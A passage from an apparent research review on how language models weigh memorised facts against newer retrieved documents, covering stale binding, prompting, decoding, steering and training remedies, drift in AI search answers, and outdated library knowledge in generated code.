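These readings show what the state contains at each layer, but not which component put it there or whether changing it would change the answer, so they do not establish what causes the failures. To test that, the researchers would have to replace part of the state in a failed run with the same part from a successful one, which they did not do. They also scored each club by the first tokens of the distinctive words in its name, but in a third to a half of the replies the model began its answer with a different token. Even so, the readings near the end of the network matched the model's answer about 85%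 of the time.

The order of the prompt may be part of the cause. The fact sheet and the question came before the Wikipedia page, and a token can receive information only from earlier tokens, so the page could not weaken recall where they mentioned the player. Only the last mention, at the start of the answer, followed the page. In the experiments by Paraselli and colleagues, the name came after the document, and the false statements did weaken recall there. Neither study tests this explanation, but it fits the finding that repeating the prompt after each opened page corrected some failures.

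The fact sheet named the old club, so the model could have copied that name from the prompt instead of recalling it.

### Stale binding

A model can give an outdated value that it never learned in training. Suppose a user mentions a gluten-free diet early in a long conversation and later switches to a Mediterranean one. If the model still plans gluten-free meals, it has used an old value from the context. Guo, Fang and colleagues call this error stale binding in *When Context Changes* (2026).

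When prompts changed the same variable repeatedly, Qwen2.5-7B got worse as the number of old values grew, though it was nearly perfect on prompts of the same length without such changes. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of the right variable.

In tests on dialogues about preferences, when a model answered with an old value, its internal state usually still contained the current one. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the current value from the state in the final layer. In these cases, the classifier gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama, compared with 3% to 6% when labels were randomly reassigned. Yang and colleagues similarly found that the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B reflect conflicts between documents, even though models often fail to resolve them.

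Of Qwen's attention to either old or current values, the share on old ones was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model failed than when it answered correctly. The difference was largest in late layers.

Unlike Walters and colleagues, Guo and colleagues tested causes by changing the network's state. They paired 120 failed prompts with successful versions in which the earlier values belonged to other variables, then copied parts of the network's state from the successful runs into the failed ones. A score of 0 meant no improvement, and 100 meant that the current value led the old one by as much as in the successful run. Copying late states scored 78.1, while copying early and middle states scored −0.5. Copying only the old values' keys, the numbers that determine how much attention a token attracts, scored 49.2. Copying the current value's keys made the result worse, scoring −21.3. This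 suggests that old values attract too much attention.

A simplified model with one layer shows how several old values can win together. Suppose the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention. If s_c is the attention score of the current value and s₁, …, s_k are those of the k old values, then in the simplest case

P(current) / P(any old value) = e^(s_c) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_k)).

Suppose the current value gets three times as much attention as each old one. The model copies the current value 75% of the time when there is one old value, but only 37.5% of the time when there are five, even though the current value still gets more attention than any other. Search results could have the same effect when many pages repeat an old name and one gives the new name.

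In stale binding, as in the failures in qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b, the network represents the new value but still gives the old one, and late layers matter most. But in Guo and colleagues' tests, training gives the model no particular reason to prefer an invented user's old diet, so the error comes from how the network selects among values in its context. In a pure context-memory conflict, the document names only the new value, and the old one comes from the weights. Reducing attention to the old value's tokens can therefore correct stale binding, but not a remembered name that appears nowhere in the prompt.

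Search results often contain both the old value and the new one. Jin and colleagues tested a similar case by giving GPT-2 XL a prompt with two sentences, one naming a country's true capital, which the model remembered, and one naming a false capital. The model chose the true capital 97.6% of the time. By blocking attention to different parts of the prompt, they found that the model was copying the true capital from the sentence instead of recalling it from the country's name. Memory may therefore influence which of two names a model copies. This would also fit the result of Kortukov and colleagues on passages that contain the old answer.

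### How far the results carry over

Some of these findings hold for a fairly wide range of open models. In *Memory vs. Context*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the world-capitals test on 31 models with up to 32 billion weights. In every family, the scores of the remembered and the false capital separated clearly only in the second half of the network. All 31 models were more likely to give the false answer after reading a coherent passage than after reading a single sentence.

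Other results changed with small details of the prompt. Replacing "Q: What is the capital of …? A:" with "Of course, the capital of … is" changed Qwen3-14B's use of memory by 95 percentage points. Inserting about 100 words on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's use of the false capital from 29% to 93%, but the same kind of text lowered it by up to 39 points in Ministral models. Training a base model to act as an assistant reduced reliance on memory by an average of 13 points in the Qwen3 family and increased it by 21 in the Ministral family. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model. A head or layer that matters for one wording may therefore matter much less in a real search.

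In most of these experiments, the model reads one or two sentences and answers in the next few tokens, but a frontier reasoning model with search may read many pages and write at length before it answers. If its reasoning already says that Lores replaced Chriss, the model can copy its final answer from its own text, and the competition between the two names took place much earlier. In these tests, reasoning improved Qwen's accuracy on repeated changes but did little to reduce the gap between names and pictures.

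Larger models can make similar errors, but perhaps for different reasons. When a variable had 256 old values, GPT-4o answered with an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even with brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Guo and colleagues then gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels between 16 slots. When asked which parcel a slot now held, Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Opus in 18 of 40, although nine of Opus's responses reached the length limit. Both were right in all 40 cases when they received only the final state. Following such a log requires a long chain of dependent steps, so the errors may come from losing track of the parcels rather than from excess attention to old values. Guo and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to either model's internal states.

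Open reasoning models allow a closer test. Researchers could give gpt-oss-120b real search results about a fact it remembers wrongly, find where its reasoning first settles on a name, and change the internal state there to see whether the final answer changes too.

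## Methods for making models use newer information

Developers who can only send text to a model can add dates to the retrieved documents, reorder them, or ask the model to check its answer. Those who run the model themselves can also alter its token probabilities, internal state or weights. Several of these methods make the model rely more on documents, whether or not the documents are correct.

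### Dates, order and notices in the prompt

*FRESHLLMS* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2024) describes FreshPrompt, an early attempt from 2023 to make models use search results well. The method sent each question to Google unchanged and rewrote every result in one format, with its source, date, title, snippet and highlighted words. It sorted the results from oldest to newest, so the newest was closest to the question. Five worked examples at the start of the prompt showed how to use the results and their dates to reach a current answer. GPT-4's accuracy on 500 questions rose from 28.6% to 75.6%, with graders rejecting any answer that contained a false or outdated claim. On questions whose answers change within a year, accuracy rose from 12.0% to 59.2%.

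Sorting the results by date contributed little. In a simplified version of the prompt, GPT-4 scored 74.8% with results in date order, 74.0% in the search engine's order and 72.4% in random order. Date order beat the search engine's order by only four questions out of 500. The number of results mattered far more, with accuracy at 61.4% for one result and 77.6% for fifteen. Yang and colleagues found a bias towards the earliest evidence, which would work against FreshPrompt's order.

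Many passages have only a vague date, such as "a few years after the war", which makes them hard to sort or filter by date. *DeFuzzRAG* (Chen, Chen and Chen, 2026) uses a small language model to turn such phrases into ranges of years, then drops passages whose range does not overlap the period in the question. In its tests, vague dates cut one search method's hit rate, the share of questions for which it finds the right passage, from 79% to 67%. DeFuzzRAG raised the hit rate by 15.7%. It requires an extra model call for each passage, and it would not filter out an old page with a new date.

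Stating today's date and the model's cutoff takes almost no effort, but in the WikiRecentChanges tests it made GPT-OSS-120B accept more false updates as well as more true ones. Companies still rely on such statements. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of a page with that model's system prompt, includes a version dated 9 November 2026 that gives the model's reliable cutoff as the end of May 2026. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026" would when talking to someone from the current date, which software fills in. For current office-holders, Claude should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and point to web search. It should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after the cutoff that it cannot verify. Anthropic uses nearly the same wording for Claude Fable 5.1, with a cutoff at the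 end of June.

A model that followed these instructions would not have flatly denied Nicolás Maduro's capture or María Corina Machado's Nobel Prize. Without a search, though, it would have abstained rather than answered correctly.

Anthropic also uses the Opus 5 prompt to tell the model about particular events. The company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The prompt gives these dates, states that Claude knows of the events only from this notice, and instructs it not to deny that the suspension happened. Anthropic evidently expected a denial, having seen one from an earlier model. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president because the model would otherwise deny it. The error came from the model's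 training cutoff combined with its memory of Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line for version 4.7, which had a newer cutoff.

Notices like these help only with events that someone thought to include, and they also go out of date. Their effect is hard for outsiders to judge. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the published versions apply to some chats with web search turned off, and that Anthropic does not publish the versions for chats with search on. It also says that updates to these prompts do not apply to Anthropic's API, which developers use to send requests to the model. Willison quotes a Claude model's description of separate, unpublished blocks with guidelines on search and citation. If Anthropic tells Claude what to do when a search result contradicts its memory, the instruction is probably in one of those blocks.

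### Making the model compare its answer with the document

A prompt can also make the model look for a conflict before it answers. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a five-step procedure for this. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) The model states the answer the document implies, states its own answer and compares the two. If they differ, it identifies the claim responsible and judges whether that claim contradicts established history or science. It then gives its final answer.

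One test paired each of 2,250 questions with its original passage in one run and with a passage altered by a language model in another. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% of the questions correctly when given the altered passages. A five-step procedure raised this to 78.1%. A single instruction to override the passage when it contradicted established facts raised it to 73.5%, so most of the gain did not require the full procedure.

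With the original passages, however, the five steps lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%. Let f be the share of false passages. The procedure then improves overall accuracy only if

67.2(1 − f) + 78.1f > 84.9(1 − f) + 63.0f,

which requires f to exceed about 54%. If 5% of passages are false, accuracy falls from about 84% to 68%. Few search engines are bad enough to justify that as a default, though someone investigating a suspected hoax might accept it.

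The benefit also varied with the kind of error. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 88.0% on passages with a swapped name, but only from 68.8% to 71.3% on passages with shifted dates, which is within the margin of error. A claim with the wrong date may not contradict any established fact. The appointment of a new chief executive does not contradict one either, so the fourth step gives the model little basis for distinguishing a genuine appointment from a fabricated one.

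For facts that have changed, the second step is risky because it puts the outdated answer into the context. Models followed documents less often in Jeripity Venkata's two-turn test, where their earlier answers were in the conversation. Chen, Qian and colleagues did not test real updates, so the size of this effect under their procedure is unknown.

Results for other models were weaker. Three Claude models started at 76% to 79% accuracy on the altered passages and gained 2 to 5 percentage points. Part of the difference may be because Gemini wrote the alterations. The researchers also inserted a false statement into each model's written reasoning. It said that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the passage completely. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, but the Claude models' accuracy hardly changed, so their written comparisons may have had little effect on their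 final answers.

The procedure takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary answer. To reduce this, the researchers used an automated score to select the 30% of cases with the clearest contradictions and ran the five steps only on those. This achieved 68.5%, about one point more than they would expect from choosing the same number of cases at random.

### Changing the token probabilities

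Context-aware decoding, introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), leaves the prompt alone and changes how software chooses each token. The software runs the model twice, with and without the document, and favours tokens that the document has made more probable:

P(y) ∝ P(y|c,q) × (P(y|c,q) / P(y|q))^α.

Here y is a candidate for the next token, and the software rescales the results so they add up to 1. α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

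Suppose, with invented figures, that without the document a model gives the new value a probability of 0.02 and the old one 0.9. With the document, the new value has 0.4 and the old one 0.5, so the model would still most probably give the old one. With α = 1, the scores are

new: 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.02) = 8,

old: 0.5 × (0.5 / 0.9) ≈ 0.28.

After rescaling over these two values, the new one has a probability of 8 / 8.28, or about 97%.

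The calculation does not account for whether the document is true. If a forged press release moves the probabilities by the same amounts, the forged name also gets 97%. A name that was less likely without the document gains even more. If its probability without the document was 0.001 instead of 0.02, its score is 160 and its final probability is 99.8%. Models normally give some protection against implausible claims by assigning them lower probabilities, and this method partly removes that protection.

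The method can also make answers worse when there is no conflict. *CoCoA* (2025) notes that a fixed α over-corrects when document and memory agree. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.90 from memory and 0.95 with the document, and the document also raises an irrelevant token from 0.0001 to 0.002. With α = 1, the irrelevant token's probability rises to nearly 4%, and the same can happen at every later token in the answer.

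Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, measured these effects on four open models with 7 to 13 billion weights. They established which facts each model had memorized, then tested it on 400 questions in each of three situations. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly. The table also includes their own method, adaptive regime routing.

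| Model and decoding method | Memory wrong, document right | Memory right, document wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 59.5% | 4.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, context-aware (α = 1) | 21.8% | 0.8% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, adaptive | 75.0% | 33.3% | 76.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary | 89.5% | 1.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, context-aware (α = 1) | 25.8% | 0.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, adaptive | 85.8% | 15.8% | 88.3% |

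Context-aware decoding did worse even when the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, the case it was designed for. Many of the errors were in the form of the answer. Llama 3 named the right country but kept copying from the document, while Qwen stopped too early and shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". The method helps most when a document has nearly changed the model's answer, as in the worked example, where any α above about 0.06 would have changed it. In these tests the documents had usually changed the answer already, so an α of 1 mostly added noise.

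The adaptive method compares how confident the model is with and without the document. If the model's most probable token has a higher probability with the document, the method strengthens the document's influence. Otherwise, it moves the probabilities back towards those the model produces from memory. The size of the adjustment depends on how much the probability distributions with and without the document differ.

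This rule is risky for facts that have changed, because a model can give an outdated name a very high probability. In the worked example, the top probability is 0.9 without the document and 0.5 with it, so the software would shift the output towards the model's memory. The new value's share of the two values' combined probability would fall from 44% under ordinary decoding to about 28%.

Both methods need the model's full token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. They also roughly double the computation because the model has to run with and without the document.

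### Steering the internal state

Julian Minder and colleagues had found a direction in a model's internal state that sets its reliance on context. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, use a similar direction as a remedy. They chose questions that a model answered correctly by itself but wrongly after reading a false statement. For each question they recorded the internal state at the last token with and without the statement. The average difference between the two gives a direction v. While the model answers, software replaces the state h in one layer with

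h′ = h + αv,

where a positive α favours memory and a negative one favours the document. The α here is unrelated to the one in context-aware decoding.

On a set of questions with swapped names, steering towards the document raised the share of answers that followed it from 36.7% to 56.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 49.4% to 55.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Steering Llama away from the document raised its use of memory from 33.7% to 56.8%. A steering direction learned on short false statements also worked on longer, coherent passages.

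The researchers then tried the same direction on other tasks. It raised the four models' scores by 5 to 20 percentage points on one retrieval test. But that test uses deliberately false documents and rewards the model for relying on them, so the gain also measures how much more easily a false page would mislead the steered model. The gain was 1 to 2.5 points on a second test, which is much closer to an ordinary search and includes retrieved pages that could be long, outdated or only partly relevant.

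Steering also reduced accuracy on questions that the unsteered model always answered correctly when there was no conflicting document. Accuracy on these questions fell to between 85.5% and 91.7% with steering towards documents, and to between 80.8% and 98.0% with steering towards memory. Steering towards memory should not lower accuracy on these questions, so the direction probably affects more than the choice between sources. A developer could limit the harm by steering only when a conflict is likely, but would need a reliable way to detect one.

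Steering adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internal state, so only the company that runs a closed model could steer it.

### Training

Developers can instead change how a model handles documents by changing its weights, for example by fine-tuning it on counterfactual documents. Longpre and colleagues also added their name-swapped passages to the training data, with the new name as the correct answer. Memory gives the wrong answer on these examples, so the model learns to take the answer from the passage. This reduced the model's reliance on memory and improved accuracy on unfamiliar sets of questions by 4% to 7%.

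Such examples reward the model for always following the passage, even when its claim is implausible. They also usually lack a source or a date, so the model cannot learn to use either. A similar habit can form by accident, as it did in the models trained on 100 passages at once.

Other kinds of training can make models less likely to use newer information. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites evidence that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to carry out requests, can reduce its reliance on context when that context conflicts with its memory. It also cites a finding that reasoning models override explicit instructions in favour of familiar patterns.

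Reinforcement learning could in principle teach a model when to trust a retrieved document and when to trust its memory. The developer gives the model questions with documents, some true and some false, samples several answers to each question and rewards the correct ones. Because the correct answer is sometimes in the document and sometimes in memory, the model earns more reward by telling these cases apart than by always following the same source.

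As the title of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* indicates, reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. If the model gives the new value with probability 0.02, the chance that it appears in at least one of eight sampled answers is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. If a document raises that probability to 0.4, the chance is about 98%. It is therefore much easier to train a model to rely more on documents if it already follows them occasionally than if it almost always answers from memory.

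*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes one such method, Knowledgeable-R1, which trains a model to combine its memory with retrieved documents. As the title suggests, a main aim is to keep misleading text from displacing correct memories. The researchers acknowledge that they have not established how the trained model responds as the share of wrong passages changes, for example from one in five to four in five. This matters when a fact has changed recently, because most web pages may still give the old value and the model has to accept the new one from a minority of pages.

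What a model learns also depends on the mix of training examples. If nearly all the training documents that contradict its memory are right, it can get most of the reward by always following documents, and if most are wrong, by ignoring them. The model could learn a better rule if the documents had realistic sources and dates. The choice of examples can also have side effects, such as the disbelief about dates that Google DeepMind traced to fine-tuning.

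Training costs far more up front than the other methods, but it doesn't make each answer more expensive. Developers must repeat the training for each new model and check that it has not harmed the model's other abilities.

### Deference against scepticism

Most of these methods move a model along a scale between deference to documents and scepticism about them. Jiang and colleagues measured the whole scale by combining the probabilities with and without the document:

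P(y) ∝ P(y|q)^(1−τ) × P(y|c,q)^τ.

At τ = 0 the model answers from memory, at τ = 1 it decodes as usual, and above 1 the formula becomes context-aware decoding with α = τ − 1. At τ = 0, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 2% of the questions where its memory was wrong and the document was right, and 92% of those where its memory was right and the document was wrong. At τ = 0.75, it correctly answered 71% and 18%, respectively.

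The better setting depends on how often conflicting documents are right. If nine in ten are right, increasing τ from 0 to 0.75 raises overall accuracy from 11% to about 66%. If only one in five is right, the same change lowers it from 74% to about 29%. Sun and colleagues found that the appropriate balance also depends on the task.

An average can hide the danger from planted text, because someone who plants a false page chooses the question it will affect. Chen, Qian and colleagues simulated the worst case by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 questions, each with a common misconception as the only retrieved document. The model answered 15.0% correctly with an ordinary prompt and 62.0% with the five-step check. The researchers did not test it without a document, so it is unclear how many of the questions it could have answered from memory.

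Prompting a model to be sceptical can also make it less accurate. When Vu and colleagues added a request to FreshPrompt to check whether the question had a valid premise, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 36.3% to 59.7% on questions with false premises but fell from 62.5% to 27.1% on questions with valid ones. GPT-4 gained 6.4 percentage points on false premises and lost only 2.9 on valid ones, which suggests that a more capable model can be sceptical with less loss of accuracy. Perplexity made the same kind of error as GPT-3.5 when it rejected the question about Maduro, whose premise was valid.

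A method can improve on this trade-off only if it uses something that differs between true and false documents. The adaptive decoding method uses confidence. In three of the four models, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points when the document was right and rose by 15 to 17 when it was wrong, so the method raises overall accuracy on conflicting documents if more than about 13% to 20% of them are false. In the fourth, Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose in both cases, but it also rose by 12 points when document and memory agreed, so some of the gain probably came from tidier answers.

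When facts have changed, a document's source and date should be better clues than confidence to which information is right. Such clues can be used to discard unreliable pages before the model answers. Repeating the question after a long page is meant to improve how well the model reads the page, not how much it trusts it. Adding realistic sources and dates to WikiRecentChanges would allow a direct comparison of the decoding, steering and checking methods, which their developers did not test on it.

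## How behaviour changes while the weights stay the same

A developer can keep the same model, prompt and decoding method and still get different answers a month later. The weights determine how the model responds to a given context, but the contents of that context depend largely on the web, which changes every day.

### Fixed responses to changing contexts

The weights fix P(y|q,c), the probability of answer y to question q given context c. Let R_t(c|q) be the probability that the model has context c in front of it when someone asks q on date t. The probability of the answer on that date is then

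P_t(y|q) = Σ_c R_t(c|q) P(y|q,c),

where the sum runs over all possible contexts. On the right-hand side, only R_t depends on the date.

The decision to search enters through R_t, which therefore describes the model as well as the web. Suppose the model makes requests r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, the last of which is the decision to stop, and the tools return results o₁, o₂, and so on. Then

R_t(c|q) = Π_i π(rᵢ | q, requests and results so far) × E_t(oᵢ | rᵢ).

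Here π is the probability that the model makes a request, and E_t is the probability that the tool returns a certain result on date t. The weights fix π. If the model stops without making a request, c contains no documents and the model gives its closed-book answer.

Other parts of the context change too. Even a model that never searches gets a slightly different context each day, because the prompt usually includes today's date. Companies also edit the model's instructions and replace its search tools without changing the weights.

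A model's accuracy can change even when its behaviour does not. A model that answered "Jamie Miller" to "Who runs PayPal?" on both 28 February and 1 March 2026 would have been right on the first day and wrong on the second.

### An illustration with invented figures

Suppose that a fact has changed since a model's cutoff and that the model searches 90% of the time when someone asks about it. It answers correctly 95% of the time when the results include a fresh page, 30% when they include only old pages (some of which may mention a planned change), and 5% when it doesn't search. If fresh pages appear in half of the result sets, its accuracy is

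0.9 × (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 57%.

Some weeks later, more sites have reported the change and fresh pages appear in 95% of the result sets. Accuracy is now

0.9 × (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.30) + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 83%.

The model learned nothing in between. Its accuracy cannot exceed 86%, however good the web becomes, because it still doesn't search 10% of the time. If the company then changed its instructions so that the model always searched, accuracy would rise from 83% to 92%, again without any change to the weights.

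These are averages over many questions or runs. On a single question, a small change in the evidence can flip the answer. Suppose again that a model's memory favours Alex Chriss over Enrique Lores by 9 to 1, but each page naming Lores only doubles his odds.

| Pages naming Lores | Odds for Lores | Probability of "Lores" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
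| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% |

If the software always picks the more probable name, the first three pages have no visible effect and the fourth changes the answer. If it samples, the share of correct answers rises gradually, but when the two names are about equally probable, two people who ask on the same day will often get different answers. When one name is far more probable than the other, one more page hardly matters. With odds of 1,000 to 1 against Lores, a fourth page would still leave his probability below 2%.

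### Changing the search tool but not the model

Researchers can isolate the effect of R_t by keeping a model fixed and changing what its search tool returns. Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*. They treat ordinary web search as having a date limit that is always today, and then set the limit to other dates.

Agents had to complete the abstracts of papers on scientific breakthroughs after software hid half or three-quarters of the words. They could search Google, but only for material from before one of three dates: three years before the paper's publication, the date of publication, or three years after it. The quality of the completed abstracts varied with the date limit, but less so for more capable models.

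In a second test, the agents chose among search tools that each covered a single year. By default they chose the most recent year, although the papers were often much older. An instruction to reason step by step made them try other years. On papers from 2015 with half the words hidden, the instruction raised the similarity between the original text and GPT-4-turbo's version from 0.783 to 0.859 (1 means the same), but lowered it for GPT-3.5-turbo from 0.794 to 0.607.

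These experiments show that a date limit alone can change what a model writes. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect is for facts that change, because the task was to reconstruct a fixed text. The models, the newest of which was GPT-4o, may also have memorised some of these well-known abstracts.

Hu and colleagues provide a more recent comparison. They put their 144 questions to two models with different search tools, and with none.

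| Search tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 16.7% |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1% | 31.9% |
| Tavily | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Anthropic's search for Claude | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| OpenAI's search | 70.1% | 42.4% |

GPT-5.4's accuracy varied by 34 percentage points across search setups, with the same weights and questions. Three of the four search tools made it less accurate than it was without search. Qwen, which could answer few of the questions from memory, was more accurate with every search tool than without one, and did best with Anthropic's.

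Switching search tools changes the format of the results as well as the pages retrieved. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5.4 to use its own search, which would help explain why the model worked so much better with that tool than with the others. Part of the gap may therefore come from π, the way the model words its requests for an unfamiliar tool. For anyone who relies on the model, the source of the gap makes no difference, because an accuracy figure describes a model together with its search tool.

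### Telling drift from chance

It is harder to show that R_t changes by itself over time, because AI search gives different answers even to people who ask at the same moment. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) measured this variation by sending 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each for Germany and for the United States. Every prompt called for a list, such as products or warning signs. Two answers to the same prompt put different items first 32% of the time. The answers all came from 11 to 14 July 2026, and those further apart in time were no less alike, so the variation was chance rather than drift.

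The cited sources also vary when a query is repeated. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compared the websites cited in repeated runs of the same query. The overlap, meaning the sites in common as a share of all the sites in either answer, was about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. On Reddit Answers, which draws only on Reddit posts, back-to-back repeats returned identical sources in 41.8% of pairs for one set of communities and 24.6% for another, according to *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026). *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) ran pairs of simultaneous queries and found AI search less consistent than traditional Google search in every comparison.

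A study of drift therefore has to compare answers from different dates with repeated answers from the same date. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues use a formula for comparing two search systems that would also work for two dates. If s₁₁ is the average similarity between answers from the first date, s₂₂ the same for the second date, and s₁₂ the average similarity between answers from different dates, then

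drift = ½(s₁₁ + s₂₂) − s₁₂.

A result of zero means that waiting changes the answers no more than asking again immediately.

Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, repeated thousands of queries about two months apart. Only 18% of the links in Google's AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for Google's ordinary results, although the topics the answers covered stayed much the same. The researchers did not repeat these queries on the same day, so nobody can tell how much of this apparently large drift was chance.

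In their test on questions with a yes, no or mixed answer, randomness was set to its minimum where the system allowed it. The answer still changed within five minutes for 9% to 27% of the questions, depending on the system. After 24 hours, the figures were only slightly higher, at 10% to 28%, so nearly all of the change had appeared within the first five minutes. In one case, AI Overviews answered that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, and five minutes later that it does. Since the border had not changed, the two answers were probably almost equally likely, and a different set of snippets or a different random choice was enough to switch between them.

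The clearest evidence of drift comes from *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026). Every day from 24 June to 21 September 2026, Chen and Koudas sent 651 questions about US home internet to GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Perplexity's Sonar, all with web search. They measured how closely two-week periods matched in which pages of a website each system cited often and which it cited rarely. Within a single period, 63% to 67% of the variation was repeatable and the rest was chance.

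| System | Variation still shared two weeks later | Ten weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 nano) | 40% | 14% |
| Gemini | 47% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 22% | 0% |

After ten weeks, ChatGPT had kept only about a fifth of the repeatable part of its pattern. Chen and Koudas point out that the systems write new queries for every answer. New queries alone would cause the same amount of variation every day, so something else must have changed over the weeks to cause the steady decline, such as the pages, the search index or the software around the model. The Perplexity figures rest on little data, because its model cited nothing in 96% of its answers.

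Some behaviour stays stable, and much of it comes from memory. ChatGPT put brands it already knew into its queries, and 46% of the brands it mentioned had no supporting page. These names come from the weights, whatever the web contains. Chen and Koudas measured citations rather than correctness, so their results show that the contexts drift, but not how often the drift makes a right answer wrong.

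### When outdated knowledge goes into code

Programmers build most software on libraries, packages of ready-made functions that other people maintain and change. A model that writes code from memory may call a function that no longer exists or use an old name for an argument. The program then fails or does something its author did not intend.

*Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Le Hai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from w3lib, a Python library for handling web pages. A model called one of the library's functions with an argument named "base_url", but the argument was named "baseurl" in the installed version, so the program stopped with an error. The model may have guessed a plausible name rather than remembered an outdated one, but checking the installed code would have corrected either mistake.

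Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested how much documentation helps. They collected 270 changes made to popular Python libraries after December 2023, later than the training cutoffs of all 11 models they tested. Each model had to write a short program using the changed function. With a one-line description of the change, 74.6% of the programs tried to adopt it, and 42.6% of those ran. Adding the full documentation raised these figures to 92.9% and 66.4%. Multiplying the averages suggests that the share of all programs that both tried to adopt the change and ran roughly doubled, from 32% to 62%.

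The models had the most trouble with functions that stayed in the library but changed in some detail, usually a parameter. Even with documentation, only 58% of the programs that adopted such a change ran, compared with about 64% for new functions and 77% for replacements of withdrawn ones. A modified function conflicts most directly with memory, since nearly everything the model remembers about it is still true. Asking the models to reason first and then check their code raised the overall share of programs that ran from 66% to about 74%. These figures don't measure whether the programs gave correct results, and the models, which included CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, were old.

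Le-Anh and colleagues tested newer models on 316 tasks, each with an older and a newer version of the libraries installed. They counted a solution as correct only if it passed its tests. The table shows the share of solutions that passed.

| What the model received | GPT-OSS-120B, older libraries | GPT-OSS-120B, newer | Kimi K2.5, older | Kimi K2.5, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 26.7% | 36.8% | 31.5% | 41.4% |
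| Name and version of the library | 28.6% | 36.1% | 35.3% | 44.3% |
| Official documentation | 30.8% | 38.0% | 35.6% | 40.4% |
| Relevant source code of the installed library | 33.0% | 39.1% | 37.7% | 46.3% |

Both models did about ten percentage points worse with the older libraries, apparently because their memory was too new for the software, the reverse of a stale answer. The right version depends on the computer that runs the code, which is information the weights don't contain. Giving the version number alone improved Kimi's score by three to four points. This suggests that its weights held information about several versions and the number helped it select the right one, much as a date in a question helps a model choose between two office-holders in its memory.

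Documentation helped unevenly and slightly lowered Kimi's score on the newer libraries. The source code helped in every case, but by at most about six points. Most failed programs ran without an error but gave a wrong result. The number of these failures hardly changed with the extra material (413 with the task only, 420 with the source code), and many of them probably had nothing to do with library versions.

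The form of the documentation also matters. In *NovelAPIBench* (2026), models given runnable examples and a clear description of the interface did nearly as well as models given a much fuller set of material. Models did worse with retrieved documentation than when the researchers supplied the right pages, sometimes even when the search had found the right function.

A computer can reject outdated knowledge in code, unlike outdated facts about companies and people, because a call to a missing function produces an error message that the model can read. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, used this in Rust, a language whose compiler checks programs strictly before they run. They showed seven models the compiler's error messages while the models were still writing, instead of after they had finished. On two kinds of task, including writing code for recently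 changed libraries, this further reduced errors and produced more working programs in most combinations of model and task.

The software around a model also affects how often it looks things up. *Update from Hell* (2026) gave coding agents 203 library-upgrade tasks. GPT-5.5 consulted documentation, release notes or similar evidence in 18 tasks when run in GitHub's Copilot CLI, 47 in Claude Code, 72 in OpenCode and 97 in OpenAI's Codex. It inspected the installed library much more often, in 151 to 178 tasks depending on the program. The four programs give the model different instructions and tools, so they change the context that π depends on in the formula.

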